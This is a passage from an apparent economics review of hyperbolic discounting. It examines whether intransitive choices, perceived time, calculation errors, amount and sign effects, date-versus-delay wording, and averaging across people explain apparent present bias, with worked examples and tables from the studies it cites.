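- She takes the $76 over the $87, which is worth $74 to her now.
- She takes the $87 over the $100, which is worth $85 to her in six months.
- She takes the $100 over the $76, because judged over the whole year it is worth $80.

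Her choices violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. She prefers the $76 to the $87, the $87 to the $100, and the $100 to the $76, so her choices can't be explained by giving each option a value of its own. She makes all three choices on the same day, so a change of preference over time can't explain them either.

Roelofsma and Read observed such circles directly. They had people choose between pairs of four options: 7 guilders in one week, 8 in two, 9 in four and 10 in seven. In the most common circle, people took the earlier sum in each neighbouring pair but chose 10 guilders over 7. The German evidence is less direct, because Dohmen and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between €119 in six months and a larger sum in twelve. They inferred the answer from choices involving €100, which requires assumptions about how people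 value the extra €19.

The value such a person places on a delayed reward therefore depends on what she compares it with. The $100 in a year is worth $80 now if she compares it directly with money today, but $72 if she discounts it first to the six-month date and then to today. Scholten and Read conclude in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs* that people weigh the difference in money between the options against the difference in time, rather than first working out a present value for each. An analyst who knows only the amounts and dates can still predict her choice from a given pair, but cannot recover from those choices a single ranking of all three options.

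## Perceived time and errors of calculation

A person may discount a one-year delay less than twelve separate one-month delays because a year does not feel twelve times as long as a month. Her discount rate could be constant over time as she perceives it, but appear to fall as delays lengthen if a researcher measures them in calendar months.

Many sensations grow more slowly than whatever causes them. According to the Weber-Fechner law in psychology, the smallest change a person can notice in a stimulus is proportional to the size of the stimulus, so the sensation grows with the logarithm. Suppose that a delay of t weeks feels like

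f(t) = ln(1 + at)/a

weeks, where a sets how strongly she compresses long delays. If she discounts felt time at a constant rate r, then

D(t) = e^(−r·f(t)) = (1 + at)^(−r/a)

With r = a = 0.2 per week, this is 1/(1 + 0.2t), the hyperbola that produces both choices in the running example. Taiki Takahashi proposed this explanation in 2005. *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date Delay Effect* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026) cites work by Takahashi and colleagues in which logarithmic time improved models of discounting.

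This account predicts dynamic reversals as well as static ones. With a = 0.2, a week that starts now feels like 0.91 of a week, while a week that starts in ten weeks feels like 0.32. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110. By week ten, the same wait feels almost three times as long as it did when she made the plan, so she takes the $100.

Her patient plan is then the mistake. If she perceived every week at its full length and still discounted at 20 percent a week, the $110 would be worth $90 to her on the day the $100 was due, so she would take the $100 in both choices. Strotz's rule of trusting decisions about distant dates would give the wrong answer here.

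If people perceived a delay as the logarithm of its distance from today, they would also discount the second half of a year less than the first. The German participants in the study by Dohmen and colleagues did not do this. Their answers fit better with Read's formula, in which people compress the length of each interval, whenever it starts.

### How long a year feels

In 2009, Gal Zauberman and colleagues measured how long delays felt to people. According to *Looking ahead* (Bradford, Dolan and Galizzi, 2019), participants imagined a day some months away and marked how far off it seemed on a line from "very short" to "very long". The delays ranged from three months to three years, and the choices about money were hypothetical. When Zauberman and colleagues fitted discount rates to the felt durations, they could reject hyperbolic discounting.

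Bradford and colleagues repeated the test with real money and shorter delays. At the London School of Economics, 178 people marked how far away tomorrow and five dates from one to 52 weeks ahead felt. They then made 108 choices between £100, either that day or the next, and a larger sum after one of the same delays. The researchers divided each person's marks by that person's mark for tomorrow to express every delay in felt days. The table gives the estimated annual discount rates.

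| Delay | Using calendar time | Using felt time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 111% | 23% |
| 1 week | 95% | 15% |
| 4 weeks | 90% | 13% |
| 13 weeks | 77% | 12% |
| 26 weeks | 63% | 12% |
| 52 weeks | 56% | 12% |

When discount rates are calculated using perceived time, those from one week onwards are statistically indistinguishable, and only the rate for the first day differs. Rates were also higher when the £100 was due that day than when it was due the next. Bradford and colleagues conclude that compressed time perception explains most of the hyperbolic pattern and that the remainder resembles Laibson's β.

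The first-day effect may arise because the reward for waiting a day was too small to matter to participants. The highest rate on offer was 80 percent a year, which on £100 comes to about 22p for one day. Someone who ignores 22p looks extremely impatient, even though she would have had to take a cheque to the bank on either date.

The size of the corrected rates is also puzzling. In the researchers' fitted curve, a year feels only about 32 days further off than tomorrow. A year's discounting then happens in about a month of felt time, so the annual rate should rise, yet it fell by about four fifths. Bradford and colleagues note that the lower rates are closer to market interest rates, but the compression of perceived time alone cannot produce them, so the flat pattern in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks.

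The study also does not show that perception explains differences between people in discounting. If it does, those who compress time most should have the most steeply falling calendar rates, but Bradford and colleagues corrected everyone's rates with the same average curve. Participants did differ in how they perceived time. About a third of them underestimated how long they had spent in the laboratory, which had no windows or clocks. These people tended to mark future delays as longer, but that does not show whether they also discounted differently.

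People who mark a line to show how long a delay feels may be responding to the numbers rather than to time. Bradford and colleagues mention that people seem to represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, which could explain why someone places 52 weeks too close to 26. To find out whether time matters, a researcher needs a task with the same numbers and no delay.

### Shrinking money without a delay

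The economist Ryan Oprea devised tasks of this kind for gambles, and Enke and colleagues adapted them to discounting. In an atemporal mirror of the running example, the near choice would be between $100 and "$110 shrunk by 4% once", and the distant choice between "$100 shrunk by 4% ten times" and "$110 shrunk by 4% eleven times". The experimenter immediately pays whichever option the person picks. The second option is worth more in both pairs ($105.60 against $100 in the near choice, and $70.20 against $66.50 in the distant one). Anyone who takes the first option gets less money, and no preference about time can justify that choice.

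Enke and colleagues recruited 500 people online. Each completed 18 lists of choices about delayed payments and 18 mirrors of those lists, which replaced the delay by shrinking the payment once for each month. On a typical list, a participant chose between $50 in a year and sums today that fell from $50 to $2 in steps of $2. In the mirror, the $50 in a year became $50 shrunk twelve times. Delays ranged from a week to seven years. Half the participants, chosen at random, began with the mirrors, and nobody knew about the second task while doing the first. The researchers analysed only the task each person did first, except where they needed both sets of answers.

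In the mirrors, participants undervalued money after a few steps of shrinking and overvalued it after many, which is the hyperbolic pattern. In the table, which compares the two tasks, "annual impatience" is the percentage of its value that a payment loses per year, so the correct answer in the mirrors is always 39 percent.

| | Delayed payments | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in annual impatience for each extra year | 5.8 points | 5.1 points |
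| β, estimated from the shape of the curve | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| δ per month | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Fall when people judge an interval whole instead of in halves | 7.6 points | 9.9 points |
| Change when both dates move later by 4 or 6 months | down 4.2 points | up 3.8 points |

In their text, Enke and colleagues report slightly different figures for the first row, 5.6 and 4.8 points, and conclude that impatience declines 86 percent as steeply in mirrors as over real delays. The figures in the table give 89 percent, and combining both halves of the session gives 77 percent. By all three estimates, people produce most of the hyperbolic curve even when nothing is delayed.

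The estimates of β show how misleading the curve can be. The mirrors fix the discount factor at 0.96 per step, and the fitted model recovers it. But the model also gives a β of 0.85, which an economist would normally read as a present bias strong enough to make the person in the running example take the $100. In the mirrors, β measures only mistakes. It is 0.15 below 1, compared with 0.23 below for delayed payments, so errors of this size could account for about two thirds of the apparent present bias.

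The fourth row concerns subadditivity, the tendency to discount an interval more when judging it in parts. This tendency is at least as large in the mirrors, so the people in the German study may have treated six and twelve months too similarly because they miscalculated, regardless of how long a year felt to them.

Participants who gave low values in the mirrors tended to do the same for the matching delayed payments, with a correlation of 0.34 after Enke and colleagues removed differences between the problems. They point out that few measures predict choices over time so well. But this correlation concerns the values people gave, not the shape of their curves. Someone who habitually switches early on any list would contribute to the correlation without being hyperbolic in either task.

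### Signs of error in ordinary choices

The mirrors show that errors can produce a hyperbolic curve. To test whether they also do so when people judge real delays, Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people to value hypothetical payments due in up to seven years. After each list, participants said how certain they were that they actually valued the later payment within the $2 range where they had switched. The researchers call any answer below 100 percent cognitive uncertainty, meaning doubt about one's own valuation. Each participant also filled in two of the lists twice.

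Participants expressed some doubt about 75 percent of their decisions, and they gave different answers on 60 percent of the repeated lists. As the delay increased from about a month to seven years, their annual impatience fell by a factor of 4.5 when they had doubts and by a factor of 2 when they had none. Individual participants also gave more hyperbolic answers on the lists they doubted most.

Another 500 people made similar choices about food delivery vouchers worth $40 to $50, with a one in four chance of receiving one. Each voucher was valid for only seven days, so people could not easily save it. The estimated β was again higher when people were certain (0.95) than when they were not (0.85). The corresponding estimates for hypothetical money were 0.87 and 0.72.

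Enke and colleagues then singled out the decisions about hypothetical money in which participants had no doubts and gave the same answer twice. Impatience declined only a tenth as steeply in these decisions as in the rest, and the researchers infer that errors cause at least 90 percent of the decline. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the link between consistency and exponential discounting may come from the limits of the lists. People who switch at the very top or bottom of a list are likely to repeat their answer whether or not they have thought about it, which Enke and colleagues acknowledge makes them look artificially consistent. Switching near the top for short delays and near the bottom for long ones also looks exponential.

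The researchers also deliberately made the problems harder for 302 further participants by writing either the amounts or the dates as algebraic expressions and allowing only 25 seconds. A payment of $40, for example, became "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" dollars. Average doubt rose from 22 to 35 percent, and the decline in impatience steepened from 6.9 to 8.8 points a year. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the algebra from that of the time limit, but a preference about time should not depend on how a date is written.

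Subadditivity also grew, almost doubling when the problems were harder. Among people without doubts, the estimated subadditivity is close to zero for vouchers but 3.6 points, and statistically significant, for hypothetical money, although Enke and colleagues say that such people show none. Doubt is therefore associated with most of the effect, but not all of it.

### The reversal that these errors don't explain

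Treating short and long waits too much alike cannot cause the reversal in the running example, because both choices involve a one-week wait.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Enke and colleagues stressed that their results leave room for real present bias, although they attribute most of the hyperbolic curve to error. They compared a wait of four or six months starting today with an equally long wait starting four or six months later. Annual impatience was 4.2 points lower for the later wait, whereas in the mirrors the corresponding change was in the opposite direction. The drop in impatience between the two waits was no larger when people had doubts, and it disappeared when the problems were harder.

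If people make the same errors with real delays as in mirrors, the errors may hide some present bias. If errors raise impatience for the later wait by 3.8 points, a preference for the present would have to lower it by about 8 points to leave it 4.2 points lower overall. This assumes that the two effects add together, which nobody has shown.

Still, the measured effect is small. If people discount a payment by 40 percent per year when the wait starts today, a difference of 4.2 points corresponds to a β of about 0.97. That is much closer to 1 than the 0.77 that the same participants' curve suggests, and similar to what Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found for money at Berkeley. A β of 0.97 would not make the average person take the $100 in the near choice. But the money was hypothetical and the vouchers took up to ten hours to arrive, so none of the payments was immediate, and the experiment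 may have missed a preference that fades within hours.

### Models of noisy valuation

Several economists and psychologists had already suggested that people look impatient because they see the future imprecisely. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson describe someone who has no impatience at all but has to imagine what a later reward will be worth to her. Let u be its true value and s her impression of it, which is u plus a random error. The error has variance σ²t, so it grows in proportion to the delay. She also knows that rewards of this kind are worth μ on average, with variance v. By Bayes' rule, if both distributions are normal, her best estimate is

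μ + D(t)·(s − μ), where D(t) = v/(v + σ²t) = 1/(1 + kt) and k = σ²/v

If μ is zero, she values the reward on average at u/(1 + kt), which is a hyperbola. With k = 0.2, she will usually take the $100 in the near choice, although she would wait if she could see the $110 clearly. She will also abandon plans to wait, because in week ten she again sees the $100 clearly but not the $110.

Such a person does not want to bind herself, because she always acts on her best estimate and expects to keep doing so. This fits most experiments, in which people are reluctant to pay for commitment. It fits less well with the Berkeley experiment, where the people who accepted the free commitment device were those who had revised their plans most.

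Samuel Gershman and Rahul Bhui add that people can reduce the error by attending more closely, and will do so when more is at stake. In Ferdinand Vieider's model, people perceive the delay itself imprecisely. Suppose someone senses delays on a logarithmic scale and gives equal weight to what she senses and to a typical delay of twelve months. On average she treats one month as about 3.5 months and seven years as about 32 months. She therefore discounts the short delay too much and the long one too little, as the participants did in the mirrors.

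In a mirror, however, there is no future enjoyment to imagine and no duration to perceive. Enke and colleagues conclude that models attributing the noise to time need a different interpretation. In their view, people find it hard to apply a repeated reduction to a sum, whether the reduction comes from time or from an instruction. They note that answers varied more between people as the number of steps grew, even though the mirrors gave everyone the same discount factor. The spread grew almost as much as it did with real delays.

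The mathematics of these models can still apply after this change. If people compress the number 84 in the same way whether it counts months or steps, Vieider's model explains both tasks once its noise applies to numbers. Perceived time is then a special case, and the slider in London may have recorded part of the same effect. Perceived time could still have a separate effect, because the mirrors do not reproduce the whole decline. A study that measured felt durations, mirror valuations and delay choices in the same people could show how large that separate effect is.

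### Are mirrors a fair test?

Defenders of hyperbolic preferences can object that participants misunderstood the mirrors. This objection has been debated most for gambles, where *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) first reported such results. In an example from the blog Data Colada, the mirror of a 10 percent chance of $25 is 10 percent of $25 for certain. People valued these riskless sums much like gambles.

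Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data. The abstract in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025) attributes Oprea's results to measurement error from a confusing design. The effect seemed to disappear when the critics excluded the three quarters of participants who had made an error in the training questions and looked at the median answer. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) responds that the effect remains in the average answers of those who made no errors, and that the median describes such data poorly.

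The delay results also rely mainly on averages, so a confused minority could affect them. But that minority would have to be large, because 61 percent of participants had an estimated β below 1 in the mirrors.

In experiments on gambles with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (*When Are Decisions Improvable?*, 2026) found that some participants thought the riskless tasks involved risk. Among those who understood the tasks, answers resembled choices over gambles much less, including for the Allais pattern. Similarly, a participant who reads "$50 shrunk twelve times" might think of twelve months and answer as she would about a delay. This is less likely because half the participants in Enke and colleagues' experiment valued the mirrors before seeing any question about delays. Bernheim and colleagues did not test mirrors of delay, so their results do not show that Enke and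 colleagues' experiment has this problem.

They also question whether cognitive uncertainty is a sign of error. Their participants often said they lacked confidence in a choice because they could not know how the gamble would turn out. In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) asked 206 people what they meant by this explanation. About three quarters of the relevant answers were that the risk made it hard to decide which option was best. Enke and Graeber concede that doubt does not always indicate a mistake, but argue that their conclusion about discounting rests on the combined evidence from doubt, inconsistency, mirrors and harder problems. Doubt about the outcome should matter less in the delay experiment, because the researchers had told participants to assume that the payments were certain.

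Doubt may also be reasonable, since a person can be unsure, to within $2, what $50 in seven years is worth to her without having miscalculated. She may have no exact value in mind. People who worry about mistakes are at least open to correction. In an earlier paper, Enke and Graeber found that they were twice as likely as others to follow expert advice to be more patient.

The lists can also make the average answer look hyperbolic, even if nobody follows a rule that neglects the number of steps. The correct value of $50 shrunk once is $48, near the top of a list that runs from $50 to $2, so careless answers will tend to be too low. After 84 steps the correct value is $1.62, below the bottom of the list, so careless answers will tend to be too high. Converting answers to annual rates magnifies the errors. Someone who values $50 shrunk once at $46 is one line off, but her annual impatience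 comes out at 63 percent instead of 39. The lists for delayed payments have the same limits, so this objection does little to support the view that hyperbolic discounting is a genuine preference. It does suggest that carelessness contributes to the curve, in addition to a faulty way of valuing delay.

Participants could also earn a real bonus in the mirror tasks, while the delayed payments were hypothetical. Enke and colleagues needed hypothetical money to study delays of seven years, and they cite a review by Cohen and colleagues that found little systematic difference between choices over real and hypothetical rewards. The voucher experiment confirms the link between doubt and hyperbolic choice with real rewards, but it did not include mirror tasks.

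Whether the findings extend to effort is unknown. Enke and colleagues suspect that they do, because dividing work between dates requires just as much weighing up. But participants at Berkeley revised their plans even though the two dates stayed the same, so neglecting the length of an interval cannot explain the revisions. An experimenter could test the idea with a mirror for work, in which people choose between copying 20 lines and "30 lines shrunk by 4% ten times", with all the work to be done immediately.

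## Effects of amount, sign and wording on discount rates

A discount function gives each delay a weight that doesn't depend on what is delayed or how an experimenter describes the delay. If the person in the running example values next week's dollars at 90 cents each, she should do so whether the amount is $11 or $110, whether she is receiving a payment or paying a bill, and whether the money is due "on 14 October" or "in a week". In experiments, people's discount rates differ across all three comparisons. Some of the differences may reflect what people want, since paying a bill is a different event from receiving money. But on 7 October, "on 14 October" and "in a week" refer to the same day, so someone who chooses differently because of the wording isn't expressing a preference about outcomes.

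### Small sums and large sums

The magnitude effect means that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Thaler showed this clearly in 1981 with hypothetical questions. In one group of students, the median amount required in a year was $60 in place of $15 now, $350 in place of $250, and $4,000 in place of $3,000. Frederick and colleagues convert these answers into annual discount rates of 139, 34 and 29 percent.

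In *Discounting Behavior and the Magnitude Effect*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2013) review the later evidence and find the magnitude effect with real payments too, though only for sums up to about $100. In one experiment that offered 3 percent interest a day, 41 percent of students waited a week when the sum was $5, and 79 percent when it was $17.

With sums this small, rounding can produce the effect. Suppose someone wants an extra dollar for waiting, whatever the sum or the length of the wait. On $10, that dollar implies an annual rate of 1,178 percent for a wait of three days and 19 percent for six months. On $100, the rates are 121 and 2 percent, respectively. An analyst would find both a magnitude effect and a hyperbolic curve. People do round their answers; in the experiment by Benhabib and colleagues, 95.6 percent were whole dollars.

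To avoid this problem, Andersen and colleagues used larger sums. They offered 198 Danish adults either 1,500 or 3,000 kroner (about $300 or $600) immediately, or more after two weeks to a year, and each person had a one in ten chance of being paid. The paper reports conflicting mean annual rates for the smaller and larger sums: 11.3 and 7.9 percent in its introduction, but 13.6 and 11.9 percent in its results, where the medians are 7.7 and 8.0 percent. By either estimate, the effect of amount is far smaller than in most earlier studies. But the larger sum was only twice the smaller one, and Thaler's students also discounted $250 and $3,000 at similar rates, so most of the effect may occur at amounts below those offered to the Danes.

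A fixed cost of waiting would explain a magnitude effect when one payment is immediate, but it should cancel out when both are delayed. When Andersen and colleagues analysed only choices between two delayed payments, they still found a small but statistically significant effect, with mean discount rates of 15.1 and 14.2 percent.

George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (1992) tried to explain the lower discount rates for large sums as part of people's preferences. They proposed a value function v(x) in which a 10 percent increase adds a larger percentage to the value of a large sum than to that of a small one. The more usual assumption, that each additional dollar is worth less than the last, can produce the opposite pattern. For example, if v(x) is (1 − e^(−0.001x))/0.001 and a year's delay multiplies value by 0.8, a person wants 25 percent more to wait a year for $15 but 56 percent more to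 wait a year for $1,000.

Loewenstein and Prelec's value function would have to take an extreme form to fit the answers Thaler collected from students. The students treated $3,000 now as equal to $4,000 in a year, which gives a year's delay a weight of 0.75 if value is proportional to the amount in that range. They also treated $15 now as equal to $60 in a year. With the same weight, they must have valued $60 only a third more than $15, which is hard to believe.

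A milder magnitude effect could well be a stable preference. Someone may spend $15 on lunch and put $3,000 towards a car, and she need not be equally patient about both. But part of the effect may be error, if people think harder about larger sums, as Gershman and Bhui's model of noisy valuation implies.

### Losses and changes of plan

People also discount gains more than losses, which researchers call the sign effect. In a 1988 study by Loewenstein that Frederick and colleagues describe, receiving $100 now was worth as much to people as receiving $157 in a year, but losing $100 now was as bad as losing $133 in a year. For $10, the later amounts were $21 for gains and $15 for losses.

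Loewenstein and Prelec explain the lower discount rates for losses by assuming that value is more sensitive to proportional changes in amount for losses than for gains. Suppose a person multiplies the value of any outcome a year away by 0.8, and value is proportional to x^0.5 for gains and x^0.78 for losses. She would then need at least $156 in a year to give up $100 now, and would pay up to $133 in a year to avoid losing $100 now. The implied annual discount rates are 56 and 33 percent, even though the same discount function applies to both choices.

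Another explanation is that people like to have money matters settled. As *Temporal Discounting of Losses* points out, almost everyone would rather receive $5 today than in a year, but some people would also rather lose $5 today. Suppose someone discounts at 10 percent a year and would give $4 to avoid having any payment outstanding. She would give up $20 now only for at least $26.40 in a year. She would postpone a $20 bill for a year only if she then had to pay no more than $17.60, so she would rather pay $20 now than in a year. For $1,000, the corresponding sums are about $1,104 and $1,096, and the sign effect almost disappears.

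This account predicts that people are more willing to postpone large losses than small ones. *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier study that found this pattern, but Loewenstein's participants showed the opposite: they would pay 50 percent more to postpone a $10 loss but only 33 percent more to postpone a $100 loss.

Under either explanation, the sign effect could be a stable preference, and it is normal to want to be rid of a debt. But an experimenter can sometimes turn a gain into a loss by describing it differently. In a study by Andreoni and colleagues, students in San Diego tended to show more present bias when choosing when to pay money back than when choosing when to receive it, although the sums they could end up with were the same.

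Discount rates can also depend on which of two dates people learn first. In another of Loewenstein's 1988 experiments, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to get it immediately, while those who expected it immediately wanted $126 to accept the same one-year delay.

Loewenstein and Prelec attribute the difference to loss aversion, meaning that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Suppose having the recorder a year earlier is worth $82.50, and losses count 1.53 times as much as gains. To speed up delivery, she gives up money and gains a year's use, so she pays at most 82.50/1.53, or $54. To accept a delay, she gives up a year's use and gains money, so she wants 82.50 × 1.53, or $126.

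In the running example, the experimenter could offer her $100 now with the option of waiting a week for $10 more, or $110 in a week with the option of giving up $10 to be paid now. If she keeps whichever offer she starts with, she looks impatient in the first version and patient in the second. The difference could reflect a real preference if she had planned her evening around a promised recorder and would be disappointed to wait. In a questionnaire nobody has promised her anything, so the difference comes from the starting point in the question's wording.

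### Stating an amount or choosing from options

The method of asking also affects the estimated rate, even when the sums and delays are similar. Hardisty and colleagues compared matching, in which people state the later amount that would be worth the same as $300 now, with a fixed list of choices and a series of choices that a computer adjusted to earlier answers. All the payments were hypothetical. The first study described the money as a rebate or a fee from the participant's city, and the analysis covered 316 people who had passed an attention check. The second offered 276 online workers the money directly. The table gives the median estimates of k per year, using only the first method each person completed.

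| Method | Study 1, gains | Study 1, losses | Study 2, gains | Study 2, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.74 | 0.63 |
| Fixed list | 1.59 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Adjusted choices | 2.55 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

People discounted gains more than losses with every method, but the methods ranked differently in the two studies. In the first study, matching gave a lower discount rate for gains than the adjusted choices did. Matching implied that $300 now is worth $525 in a year, while the adjusted choices implied $1,065. In the second study, matching gave the highest rates.

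Hardisty and colleagues think the options suggested to people what a reasonable answer would be. The delayed sums on the fixed list went up to $85,000 in the first study but only $10,000 in the second. In the first study, people who did the matching task after a choice task also showed higher discount rates than those who did the matching task first, so seeing the options seems to have changed what they wanted.

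The options can't explain the whole reversal, though, because the median k from matching more than doubled between the studies, and people who did that task first had seen no options. The studies also used different participants, scenarios and delays. Some of the gap in the first study may have come from the list's jump from $475 to $900. Someone who wanted $525 in a year would switch at $900, and the researchers would record the midpoint, $687.50, which raises k from 0.75 to 1.29.

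It is unclear which method to trust, because answers that fit a curve closely may still be poor evidence of how someone will act. In the second study, matching fitted the hyperbola best, but the choice methods were better at predicting behaviour such as smoking and paying off credit cards, with average correlations of about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for matching.

### Dates and delays

In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005) varied how they described the timing of payments. They asked some students at the London School of Economics to choose, for example, between £370 on 26 September 2003 and £450 on 25 June 2004. Other students saw the same sums due in 4 and 13 months, or in 17 and 56 weeks. On average, students chose the larger, later sum 59 percent of the time with dates, 27 percent with months and 19 percent with weeks. The dates were about two weeks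 earlier than the matching delays, but this difference can't explain the result, because hyperbolic discounting predicts that it would make people less patient.

The difference persisted when two of the students were to receive one of their choices, at 65 percent with dates and 22 percent with delays. It also appeared in matching, where the answers implied a preference for the later sum 48 percent of the time with dates and 24 percent with delays.

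In the fifth experiment, 89 people judged equally long intervals that started at different times. Discount rates fell as the intervals moved further away when the times were described as delays, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, but showed no trend when they were given as dates. Read and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with dates had not found a falling rate either, whereas most with delays had. The earliest payment was a month away, so the result does not show whether dates would also remove a present bias that applies only to immediate rewards.

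One possible explanation is that people compare the options by simple rules instead of discounting them. Keith Ericson, John Myles White, David Laibson and Jonathan Cohen (2015) proposed a rule in which the chance of waiting rises with the score

w₀ + w₁·(x₂ − x₁) + w₂·(x₂ − x₁)/x̄ − w₃·(t₂ − t₁) − w₄·(t₂ − t₁)/t̄

where x₁ and x₂ are the two sums, t₁ and t₂ are their delays, x̄ and t̄ are the averages of each pair, and the w terms are constants. The rule predicted choices that the researchers had held back from fitting better than exponential and hyperbolic discounting did.

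It produces the magnitude effect because multiplying both sums by ten also multiplies the difference between them by ten. It can also produce the reversal in the running example. Only the last term, which contains (t₂ − t₁)/t̄, differs between the near and distant choices. This ratio is 1/0.5, or 2, for the near pair and 1/10.5, or 0.095, for the distant pair. A person who gives that term enough weight takes the $100 in the near choice but waits for the $110 in the distant one. If the experimenter instead offers the sums on 7 and 14 October, or on 16 and 23 December, the person can't compare these ratios without working out the delays. Read and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why the falling rate disappeared.

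Describing a wait by its end date may also make it seem shorter. Bröder and Krauß gave people six seconds to decide which of two periods was shorter, such as "21 days" or the time until "January 29". Periods described by their end date seemed about 17 percent shorter than the same number of days in one study and 7 percent shorter in another. Bröder and Krauß consider the smaller figure more reliable. That effect seems too small to double the share of people who wait. If someone discounts at 30 percent a year, making every delay feel 7 percent shorter lowers her rate only to about 28 percent.

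Read and colleagues found that people were more patient when a later sum was described by its date instead of its delay, but that the date had little effect when the delay was shown too. The group given only dates chose the later sum 40 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the group given only delays and 21 percent for the group given both. People probably concentrate on the delay whenever they can see it. If dates had made people more patient by giving them useful information, such as by suggesting a firmer promise or reminding them of a birthday or a bill, they should also have done so in the group given both.

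### Using one rate for several questions

A discount rate fitted to one answer can predict another badly, even for the same delay. At the rate Thaler's students applied to $15, they would have wanted $12,000 in a year in place of $3,000 now, but they asked for $4,000. A single rate fitted to both answers would fall somewhere between the two, depending on how many small and large sums the researcher asked about. People's patience relative to one another is more consistent across questions. In the first study by Hardisty and colleagues, people's answers to the matching and choice questions had a rank correlation of 0.52, although the two types of question gave very different rates.

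Researchers can account for the size and sign of a payment by fitting a value function along with the discount function. The same discount function may then apply to several questions, provided the value function is plausible. Even the difference in discount rates between delaying and speeding up a reward could be part of people's preferences, if disappointment matters to them.

This approach does not work for dates and delays, because a value function that treated "14 October" and "in a week" differently would give two values to the same money arriving at the same moment. An effect of wording alone is therefore the clearest sign of an artifact, since the researcher can tell that at least one of a person's answers misrepresents what she wants without knowing what she wants. The comparison does not show which answer that is. It also does not show that people have no time preference, since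 the students in the first experiment took the smaller, sooner sum about 40 percent of the time even with dates.

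## Hyperbolic curves from averaging exponential people

Researchers often fit one discount function to the answers of many people. If those people discount at different constant rates, the fitted function can have a rate that falls with delay. It can then predict the reversal in the running example, even though none of those people would reverse their preference.

Suppose half of a group multiplies the value of a reward by 0.80 for each week of delay and the other half multiplies it by 0.99. The table gives the present value of each offer in dollars.

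| | $100 now | $110 in 1 week | $100 in 10 weeks | $110 in 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient half, δ = 0.80 | 100 | 88.0 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Patient half, δ = 0.99 | 100 | 108.9 | 90.4 | 98.5 |
| Average | 100 | 98.5 | 50.6 | 54.0 |

The impatient members take the $100 in both the near and the distant choice, and the patient members wait in both. On average, the group favours the $100 in the near choice and the $110 in the distant one, so an analyst who saw only the last row would think the group discounted hyperbolically.

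### Why the average rate falls

In the near choice, waiting costs each member of the impatient half $12 and gains each member of the patient half $8.90, so the group on average prefers not to wait. Ten weeks out, the impatient members value both sums at about $10 and lose only $1.29 by waiting, while the patient members still gain about $8, so the group on average prefers to wait.

The same thing happens with any mixture of constant rates. Let a share wᵢ of people discount at the rate rᵢ, so that each has the discount function e^(−rᵢt). The average is

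D(t) = Σ wᵢ·e^(−rᵢt)

and it falls at the rate

R(t) = −D′(t)/D(t) = Σ pᵢ(t)·rᵢ, where pᵢ(t) = wᵢ·e^(−rᵢt)/D(t)

The pᵢ add up to 1, so R(t) is an average of the individual rates in which the impatient carry less weight as t grows. Differentiating once more gives

R′(t) = −Σ pᵢ(t)·(rᵢ − R(t))²

The sum is the variance of the rates under those weights, which is positive whenever two people's rates differ. The average rate therefore keeps falling as the delay grows and approaches the lowest rate in the group. In the example, the average rate starts at 11.7 percent a week and is 3.3 percent after ten weeks, when the impatient half has 11 percent of the weight.

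### Weitzman's economists

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied this to climate policy. He asked economists what real interest rate to use for the costs and benefits of projects against climate change, and 2,160 of them answered. As Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, describe the survey, the answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent, and their distribution resembled a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to r^(a−1)·e^(−br). Averaging e^(−rt) over that distribution gives

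D(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

When a is 1, this is the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) with k = 1/b. The algebra is the same as Sozou's for an unknown hazard rate, but here the rates belong to different people, and waiting does not change them.

Freeman and Groom estimate a at 2.54 and b at 63.08 years. With these values, a benefit one year away gets the same weight as it would under a constant discount rate of 4.00 percent. The equivalent constant rate falls to 2.41 percent at 100 years and 1.27 percent at 400.

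They also point out that Weitzman's question was ambiguous. If the economists were stating ethical views about future generations, their disagreement is real, and surveying more economists would not reduce it. If they were forecasting a future interest rate, each further forecast adds information and should make the planner more certain of the rate. Even if the 2,160 answers contained no more information than 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would be 72 percent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 percent under Weitzman's method.

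Economists also disagree about whether a planner should average in this way. *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier, 2016) argues that no social preference within the standard expected utility framework generally supports Weitzman's rule. But *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) derives a falling discount rate from an efficient division of resources among people with different constant rates, provided that they become less averse to a risk of a given size as they get richer. Impatient people consume more of their share early, so the preferences of patient people matter most for the distant future.

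### How much of the experimental evidence is averaging?

Averaging threatens the evidence on reversals less than the table suggests. The average in the table reversed because it was calculated from present values, but experimenters usually ask people to choose between the two dated sums directly. An exponential person makes the same choice whether the sums are near or distant, so the share of the group that waits cannot change. Each person also switches at the same amount on the near and distant choice lists, so the average switching point cannot change either.

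In Keren and Roelofsma's experiment, the share taking the earlier sum fell from 82 to 37 percent when both payments were moved 26 weeks later. No mixture of exponential people choosing without error would produce that fall. Errors could account for some of it, since people may choose more randomly between distant sums that matter little to them. But even on the extreme assumption that everyone who took the earlier sum in the near choice picked at random in the distant one, only half of that 82 percent would have waited. Adding them to the 18 percent who waited in the near choice gives 59 percent, slightly less than the 63 percent who did wait.

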